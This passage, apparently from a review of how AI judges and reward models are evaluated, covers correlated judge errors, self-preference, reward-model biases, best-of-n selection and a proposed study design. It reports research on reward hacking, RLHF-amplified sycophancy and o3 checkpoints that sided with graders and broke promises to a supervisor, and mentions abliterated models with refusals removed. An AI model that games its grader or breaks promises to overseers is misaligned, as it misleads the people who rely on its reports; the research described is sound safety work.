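The trait accounts for at most two-thirds of the variance in the judges' average score, however many judges the evaluator adds. If the judges' habits were unrelated, that share would approach 1 as judges were added. With shared habits, the scores of two separate panels of ten judges would correlate at 0.94, even though more than a third of the variance in each panel's scores does not come from the trait.

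### Judges, people and the gap between them

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured all the correlations needed for this subtraction. Five AI judges and three people scored the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
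|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

For linguistic acceptability, two judges agreed as well as two people did (0.36), which is respectable by the usual standard, but a judge and a person agreed much less (0.21). The difference suggests that about 15% of the variance in a judge's scores comes from something that judges share with each other but not with people. Likewise, about 15% of the variance in a person's scores comes from something that people share but judges lack. We can't tell from these numbers which group is mistaken, because people may notice unnatural phrasing that the judges miss, or they may share a preference for one dialect.

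The gap between people and judges was smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements a rater can check. Helpfulness and harmlessness usually leave more room for opinion, so the results for the other two qualities are probably a better guide to them. The effect also varied by language. The judges agreed with one another more than they did with people, by 0.23 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

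Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the judges. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are the correlations given here. For linguistic acceptability, the average of five judges correlated at about 0.38 with the mean of two people, compared with 0.25 for one judge and 0.43 for a third person. They estimate that averaging an unlimited number of similar judges would raise the correlation to only 0.40. For task quality, averaging two judges was enough to exceed the third person's correlation.

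### Wrong in the same places

Another way to detect a common habit is to see whether judges make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

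All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Using one judge from each family didn't help. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose between two answers, as they do in alignment work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors correlated at 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On each dataset, the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. Five small open-weight judges were less accurate, but their errors correlated at only 0.20 and 0.29 on the same datasets.

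Ignoring this dependence makes results look more certain than they are. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and had ten judges vote on them. In 28% of the sets, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference between the preferred and rejected answers, but a test that treated each pair as one observation did not find one.

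Wrong benchmark labels can also make judges' errors correlate, because every judge that chooses the better answer on a mislabeled item is marked wrong. Suppose that 4% of RewardBench's labels are wrong and that the judges' own mistakes are independent. Judges with 92% accuracy, the average for the three large models, would then have an error correlation of about 0.43 with each other and only about 0.1 with judges that have 66% accuracy. The observed correlations were 0.56 among the three large models and 0.07 between large and small ones, so wrong labels could explain much of the pattern.

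Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they used the small judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter. Annotators often disagreed in the related BeaverTails dataset, so labels for safety preferences may be even noisier.

The same doubt applies to a result from Rao and Callison-Burch. They took their main classifier's 84 most confident wrong verdicts on graded scales and checked what three AI judges had said about the same answers. The judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. The errors coincided even though the classifier, unlike the judges, doesn't write out any reasoning. But of the 72 errors on answers that several people had rated, 62 were on answers those people had disagreed about.

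### Agreement that comes from the rubric

Evaluators can also create shared method variance by giving every judge the same instructions. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges from different companies graded writing. When each judge wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them just the names of five dimensions, such as style and structure, restored 62% of their total agreement by the researchers' calculation, even though each judge still wrote its own criteria.

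One example is a pitch for a tutoring company in China. Judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its professional presentation, but missed that a 2021 policy had banned this kind of for-profit business. When the judges had to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, their scores ranged from 3.7 to 9.9.

This procedure also lowered average agreement across many tasks. Song and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the original consensus depended on surface features. But each judge wrote its own rubric under the new procedure, and different rubrics could have lowered agreement even if the judges had recalled nothing useful.

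Disagreement between judges often suggests that a rubric is vague, and the obvious remedy is to clarify it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this also makes judges agree more with people. They broke the rubrics of three benchmarks into 75 smaller criteria, found those on which five judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of the other criteria, chosen at random.

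On news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's α) from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control edits had almost no effect. The judges' agreement with experts didn't detectably change (the difference in rank correlation was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and on chat replies, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

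Han and Kim suggest that a model editing an ambiguous criterion lacks information about how the experts understood it. The edit may introduce a different interpretation, which every judge will then follow. In the worked example, this would raise the correlation between the judges' habits without changing the trait share.

Han and Kim's experiment can't confirm this explanation. If the clearer rubric had only removed random disagreement, that would have been a real improvement, but the rank correlation with experts would have risen by only about 0.01, well within their interval. This is because they compared the experts with the average of five judges, and averaging had already cancelled most of the random disagreement. The result does show that higher agreement among judges doesn't reliably mean better agreement with people. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so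 they may have been unusually likely to interpret the editor's wording in the same way.

### Judges and models' descriptions of themselves

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares three sources of information about the same models. Each of the 25 models rated each of 300 statements about its own tendencies 30 times, and the ratings grouped into five traits. The models also wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all of these answers for the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them. No judge rated a model from its own company.

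One trait was responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, although the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. An evaluator without the human ratings would have taken the 0.53 as good evidence of convergence. Training may give models a common idea of how a good assistant behaves, which affects both their self-descriptions and their grading. Controlling for length and formatting raised the correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings to 0.67, so those features don't explain the result.

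The evidence for a shared habit is still weak. The pattern appeared for only one of the five traits, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.042, with no correction for testing several traits. If one common factor produced all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-descriptions and people should be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. Noise in the human ratings explains little of the shortfall, because correcting for their reliability of 0.47 raises the 0.18 only to 0.26.

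Noise matters more for the study's finding on verbosity. The AI judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But people's ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this by dividing 0.44 by √0.31 gives 0.79. The judges seem to have rated verbosity mostly by length, and people may respond to length nearly as strongly, only less consistently. The gap between 0.87 and 0.44 is therefore weak evidence that people reacted to something else, such as material nobody had asked for.

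### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge can also favor one particular system, such as itself. *UDA* (2025) had large models judge one another on Arena-Hard. Models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings of those answers.

A model that rates its own answers highly may be rating them accurately. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to earlier measurements, and compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controls for quality, and still finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour other models from their own families.

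*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge favoured its own answers. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must be responding mainly to the text itself. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own model families in a set of health answers.

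If each judge favours only its own answers, the judges will disagree about which system is best, and an evaluator can notice this or bar models from grading their own answers. A preference for related or similar models is harder to detect because several judges can share it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, and tests for family preference with judges that never score their own answers. Comparing a judge with outside judges can't reveal a preference that all AI judges share, such as a liking for text that sounds like an AI assistant.

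### What a panel adds

Averaging judges that share some rating tendencies can still help, because it reduces the effect of the tendencies they don't share. In *StereoTales*, for example, 23 models and a panel of 247 people rated how harmful 1,580 associations were, such as linking Jewish characters with high incomes. The average of the 23 models correlated at 0.64 with the average human rating, higher than the best single model at 0.59. Correlations for single models ranged from 0.46 to 0.59, with a mean of 0.55.

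The size of the gain indicates how alike the models are. If they all have the same spread of scores and correlate with one another at r, then

panel's correlation with people = single model's correlation / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With k = 23, a rise from 0.55 to 0.64 implies r is about 0.72. Averaging an unlimited number of similar models would reach only about 0.65, so this panel already has almost all the gain averaging can provide.

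Part of the remaining shortfall comes from noise in the human ratings. About eight people rated each association, and the reported spread of their ratings implies that the human averages had a reliability of roughly 0.6. Even a perfect measure of what people think would then correlate with those averages at a little under 0.8.

The rest includes errors the models share. On a five-point scale, they underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, income and several other attributes by 0.13 to 0.31 points on average, and overrated the harm of gender stereotypes by 0.12. After the researchers removed differences in overall severity, the pattern was similar in nearly every model family, so adding a model from another company would probably not correct it.

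Whether a panel beats its best member depends on the task and the judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, combined 21 configurations of AI judges. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed each of them alone. Kohli's panel beat its best judge by just 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and trailed it by 6.5 on another, 77.7% to 84.2%. Identifying the best judge requires trusted labels, so a panel is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who has none.

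Choosing judges for their independence alone can also lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six large ones, which doubled the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok without the others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the large models' advantage in accuracy was much smaller, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

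### People share habits too

Human raters are a method with a different history from any AI judge's, but they also share biases with each other. Everyone on the *StereoTales* panel lived in the UK, and about 90% were White. The researchers deliberately chose a uniform panel because people from very different cultures would have disagreed more. They acknowledge that such a panel may not recognise stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, and they treat its ratings as one possible reference point rather than the moral truth. Similar backgrounds can raise agreement among people, just as similar training can among AI judges.

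Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, the people's errors correlate at roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges. The human figures are approximate because Kohli drew labels at random from the pool instead of following individual people. In these human figures, an error is any departure from the human majority, so mistakes that most people make are not counted.

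If people share the judges' habit, even the gap of 0.20 in the worked example disappears, because a judge then agrees with the human panel as closely as with another judge. The evaluator needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Comparing scores with word counts can show whether both groups reward length, and running the code in a confident answer can show whether it works.

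## What happens when a reward model's score is optimised

A grader's biases matter more when a developer uses its scores to change what a system writes. The developer can have the system write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-n selection), or train the system to write answers that score high. The score usually comes from a reward model, and any feature of an answer that raises the score becomes more common, whether it reflects the trait being measured or the grading method.

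### How one number hides the traits

A reward model, as described earlier, learns from people's choices between two answers. If r₁ is its number for the chosen answer and r₂ its number for the other, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that choice the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training lowers the loss, −log p, averaged over all pairs. A pair adds little to the loss if the model already orders it correctly by a wide margin, and a lot if the model orders it wrongly.

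The loss contains no information about why someone preferred an answer. Suppose that adding a missing step to a bread recipe, deleting an insult from it and turning it into a bulleted list each raise r by 1. Each new version then beats the original with probability 0.73, and you can't tell from that number alone whether the answer became more helpful, less harmful or merely tidier.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reward model could learn a bonus for lists. The paper examines 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A model that learned from this feature alone would add ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 to the reward of every list, even if people had chosen those answers for their content.

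### Separate numbers for each trait

A developer can instead train one reward model on helpfulness preferences and another on harmlessness preferences, as *Safe RLHF* does. A single network with two output heads takes less compute, because the network processes the answer once and each head converts the result into its own score. The developer still has to combine the scores to train a system, but can see which of them changed.

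There is little direct evidence that such models or heads stay distinct. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models behaved almost as if they had learned one preference and applied it in opposite directions. But the reward model trained on BeaverTails' helpfulness rankings scored safe and unsafe answers about equally. Whether the scores are distinct probably depends more on how annotators labelled the data than on how many heads the model has. A proper test would have both models score the same answers and compare the results with people's ratings of both traits.

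Two reward models can also share preferences that didn't come from the labels, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward models score every possible one-word answer. Compared with Llama-based models, Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher and words about individual achievement, such as "success", lower.

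To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own Gemma and Llama reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to largely remove it, and models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. The test was narrow because it used one-word answers, but the result suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness models built on the same language model could correlate for reasons unrelated to either trait.

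*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) divides the reward further, into named criteria, each with its own weight. A Gemma model labelled preferences according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the researchers fitted the weights to those labels. The weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Because this criterion had its own weight, the researchers could see the problem and penalise sycophancy, which made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

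### Picking the best of 16

The worked matrix earlier assumed that each score was 40% trait, 40% method and 20% random error. Suppose a reward model's scores for different answers to one request have the same composition, and the developer keeps the best of 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The trait's correlation with the score is √0.4 = 0.63, so the expected gain is

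trait gain = 0.63 × 1.77 = 1.12 standard deviations

The method part correlates with the score as strongly as the trait does, so it also rises by 1.12. The chosen answer is much better than average but also has much more of whatever the reward model overrates. Selecting with a reward model that had the same amounts of trait and error but no method part would raise the trait by 1.44 instead of 1.12.

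Selecting answers for one trait can conceal damage to another. If helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at −0.5 among the answers, choosing by the helpfulness score lowers harmlessness by 0.5 × 1.12 = 0.56 standard deviations. With a pure halo effect, however, the same grader's two scores correlate at +0.20, so its harmlessness score for the chosen answer rises by 0.20 × 1.77 = 0.35. A developer who monitored harmlessness with that grader would see an improvement even though harmlessness had fallen. If the grader's habits in scoring the two traits were unrelated, its harmlessness score would fall by 0.35.

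These figures assume that the trait, method and error parts are all normally distributed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that doesn't need this assumption. For any bounded feature g of an answer,

change in average g = N × covariance(g, U^(N − 1))

where N is the number of answers to choose from and U is the share of the system's answers that score no higher than this one. With N = 16, U is raised to the power of 15, which gives 0.46 for an answer at the 95th percentile and 0.00003 for the median answer. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring few per cent of answers, which may look nothing like the rest.

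Heavier tails in the method part of the score can reverse the benefit of selection. Suppose 2% of answers contain a trick, such as a phrase the reward model greatly overrates, and therefore score above every ordinary answer. These answers are all of average quality, and the rest follow the normal model.

| Answers to choose from | Trait gain without the trick | Chance of choosing a trick answer | Trait gain with the trick |
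|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 | 8% | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 28% | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.48 | 73% | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

If a rare trick raises an answer's score without making the answer better, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set helps at first, then makes the result worse. The trick would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, because it appears in so few answers. If instead the trait has the heavier tail, because a few answers are brilliant, selection does better than a model that assumes normal distributions predicts.

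### Good correlations and bad choices

The shares in this example refer to differences between answers to the same request. Evaluators often report correlations across answers to many requests, which can be much higher than correlations among answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

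Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge's scores can correlate well with the reference scores if it recognises which prompts tend to get poor answers, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to one prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

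Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Under the normal model, the share of the gain that a judge captures equals its correlation within a prompt. The last two columns have similar values for every judge, so the normal model works well when the choice is among only four answers. It may not work as well for larger sets of answers, where rare high scores matter more.

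The choice of test answers can hide a judge's weakness at telling good answers apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but it was no better at distinguishing the good answers. Recalibrating the five judges' scores raised their overall correlations by about 23% but barely changed the quality of their choices.

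GPT-5 captured 61% of the possible gain when it compared two answers directly, but only 21% when it scored the same answers separately. However, when Landesberg tested both methods at equal cost with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, also found that accuracy fell when judges had to pick a verified piece of work over four to seven flawed alternatives. Some drop is unavoidable, since a judge that is right on 80% of pairs would prefer the verified work to all five alternatives only 33% of the time if its errors were independent.

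### What reward models respond to

Some suspect features can be measured by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. To test whether a feature causes a higher reward, researchers need to edit that feature in the answers and compare the rewards.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people compared each pair. The four reward models and three AI judges they tested chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time.

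A preference for lists is not necessarily an error. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked lists too. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness. The reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), whereas the AI judges chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

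In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could tell a bias from a reasonable preference. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected, much as RewardBench's length rule did.

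Hedging also lowered the reward. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, so a system trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain.

To test flattery, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion from the user, then added a wrong one. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a different kind of flattery, which was mostly a matter of tone, so a reward model can match human judgements of praise and still prefer a user's factual error.

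The reward models' scores also correlated with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but was 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A system could therefore gain an advantage simply because its style is familiar to the reward model.

### Removing a bias or moving it

Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones, and removed it. When the five reward models then chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the average correlation between reward and length within a problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute size, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. It failed for flattery, because making the models agree less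 with mistaken users had side effects, such as making them agree less with users who were right.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had an added fault, such as jargon. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. However, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the original models had favoured these features no more than people did.

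A correction can also change behaviour it was not aimed at. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the score for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
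| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made the answers shorter, but also more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and there was no detectable change in sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, which is plausible because reward models penalise hedging and hedges add length. However, confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Part of the fall may come from pushing a small model towards short answers.

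They also prove that evaluators can't detect this problem by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer, a correction that works can produce the same test results as one that moves the bias or one that removes something valuable. This is because the outcome depends on what the system being trained tends to write, which the fixed answers don't show. The evaluator has to train the system, or select among its answers, and then measure several features of the result.

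None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than moved it. The corrections may still have worked, and twelve did improve the quality of a system's answers, but their researchers hadn't checked enough other features. When Lamparth and colleagues retested one method for removing length bias, the average correlation between reward and length, with answers from all prompts pooled, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their earlier bias for or against length.

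### Learning what the grader wants

A system might learn not only a grader's particular habits but also how to work out what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a system whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards help.

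Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whose preferences a model follows by changing what it believed about them. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and users or OpenAI's leaders want the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies use the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. The method mostly identified the right party in models that the researchers had trained to please a particular one.

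One experiment compared four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, an invented EU law. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so the later models weren't just learning the documents better. Of the four main sets of tasks, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

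A second experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

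The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% is roughly its normal behaviour. The documents had their main effect in the second row, where the checkpoint became much more honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

These were intermediate versions of one model, and released assistants that have had safety training may behave differently. The study also measured how beliefs about graders in general affected behaviour, so it doesn't show that o3 exploited a particular flaw in a reward model. But it exposes a problem for alignment scores. If a system is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty, every judge will give it a high score, and using more judges or more accurate ones won't reveal how it behaves when it expects no grader.

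### From ranking to training

Whether method variance that is harmless in a ranking becomes harmful in training depends on its kind. Severity is harmless in both. A standard training method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original system, and its ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a request multiplies all the terms by the same factor and changes nothing.

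A habit that raises the scores of only some answers is different, because training can change how often a system benefits from it. A half-point bonus for lists, like the bonus for apologies in the earlier example, favours neither of two systems that use lists equally often. But if a developer trains one of them on this reward and it goes from using lists in half of its answers to using them in all, its average score rises by 0.25 points without its answers becoming more helpful, and the bonus now favours it over the other system.

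The size of rewards also affects training. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as halving β, so the system moves further from where it started. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest system.

The best direct evidence of harm concerns sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. With best-of-n selection on those questions, the system agreed with mistaken users more often as n grew. The system was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

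There is also evidence that optimising a reward model's score is not always harmful. In the same experiment, selection made the system less sycophantic on the questions where corrections had the higher average reward. In Lamparth and colleagues' runs without a length penalty, stated confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, even though reward models penalise hedging. In PKU-SafeRLHF, training on preferences improved both helpfulness and harmlessness in every comparison.

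Moderate optimisation of an imperfect reward therefore often improves the trait, as in the best-of-16 example. But the runs without a penalty lasted only 600 steps on a small model, and the o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on. A reward model that ranks finished systems correctly may still be unsafe to train on for long, especially if nobody measures the results with a grader not used in training.

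## A study that would separate trait from method

The design below crosses several alignment traits with several kinds of method on the same systems, and also tests the judges with edited answers. None of the studies described so far does both. The design combines published methods, but nobody has run it.

### Three traits and five methods

The evaluator first defines each trait narrowly enough to check:

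- Helpfulness: the system does the task the user asked for. Refusing counts as unhelpful.
- Harmlessness: the system takes no step towards a dangerous goal and gives no instructions for one.
- Honesty: whatever the system says about what it did and found is true.

Under these definitions a rude refusal is harmless. An evaluator who cares about rudeness should add a fourth trait instead of widening the second.

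Each request is a small task with simulated tools, such as an email account or a program that runs code, and the tools keep a log. Five methods score all three traits:

1. Trained people.
2. Three AI judges from one model family.
3. Three AI judges from a second family.
4. Three reward models, one for each trait, all built on the same language model so that they form a single method.
5. Automatic checks. For helpfulness, the check is whether the finished task passes its tests. For harmlessness, it is whether the log contains a harmful step, even one that failed, so that an incompetent system gets no credit. For honesty, it is whether the system's account of its work matches the log.

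The checks are the most important addition because they don't depend on anyone's impression of the answer. Everyone who rates an answer also sees the log. The systems come from different developers than the judges, so no judge grades its own company's models.

The judges score each trait in a separate call to reduce halo. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 judges, found that separate calls lowered macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight) by 3.0 points when judges also had to explain their verdicts, but by only 0.2 points when they didn't. The judges here therefore give verdicts without explanations. Putting all the criteria in one call would add to the differences between judges, because *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that grade answers about images, found that joint calls affected some models more than others.

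### Systems, requests and edits

The sample has 60 systems, made from 20 models in three versions each. One version is the ordinary model, one has instructions to refuse when in doubt, and one has instructions never to refuse. For open models, the never-refuse version can instead be an "abliterated" copy, from which researchers have removed the internal direction that produces refusals. The three versions differ in harmlessness but have similar general ability, so differences in general ability don't dominate the sample. Because versions of the same model resemble each other, the evaluator should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole models, keeping each model's three versions together.

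Every system answers the same 60 requests, 30 benign and 30 dangerous. The numbers of requests and judges come from Anand, who calculated the most precise way to divide a fixed number of calls. For 360 calls per system on MT-Bench, that was 60 requests and six judges, with each judge grading each answer once.

Four additions make the sources of variance separable:

- Twelve systems answer all the requests a second time. The true difference between the two sets is zero, so any difference in their scores is chance.
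- On the dangerous requests, judges also score helpfulness under a second definition, by which refusing is the helpful response.
- Judges grade the answers to ten requests, 600 in all, under eight more wordings of the instructions and in two more runs with the original wording.
- The evaluator edits 100 answers in four ways. Three of the edits each lower one trait, and the fourth only adds length.

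The study needs nine wordings because three are too few to estimate wording variance reliably. Zhu simulated studies with three wordings and a true wording variance of 0.175. The estimates averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study could easily have estimated the variance as zero or twice its true value. Nine wordings would roughly halve that standard deviation.

The evaluator should also draft more edits than the study needs. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, the two AI checkers that caught most failed edits also rejected half of the good ones. At those rates, 400 usable edits would take about 900 drafts. Three people then confirm which trait each edit changed.

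### Checks before the main analysis

Repeated runs are useless if the judge didn't run again. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges was caching their responses, so at first 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies of an earlier response. This made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand found the problem because the study logged an identifier for every response. An evaluator should turn caching off, log the identifiers and confirm that no two runs share one. Anand also found that some reasoning models returned nothing when the limit on output length was too low, which removed a judge from the panel without an error message.

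The pairs with no true difference show how often the statistical test finds a difference by mistake. When Anand compared two sets of answers from the same system, the usual test found a significant difference 2.5% of the time, below the nominal 5%. A rate well above 5% would mean that the confidence intervals were too narrow.

A judge can also change during the study. Sunkavalli had every judge grade the same 12 essays at the start, between days and at the end. Partway through the study, one judge graded none of the 12 because its provider had withdrawn access.

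The evaluator can then test whether the scores respond to safety at all, which requires no trusted labels. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, developed such a test for cases like a Norwegian public agency that has to choose a model although no Norwegian safety benchmark exists. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one AI model (the auditor) questions the system and another judges the conversation. They set three requirements:

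- The scores should separate ordinary models from abliterated ones. With the more reliable judges and auditors, a random ordinary run outscored a random abliterated run at least 89% of the time.
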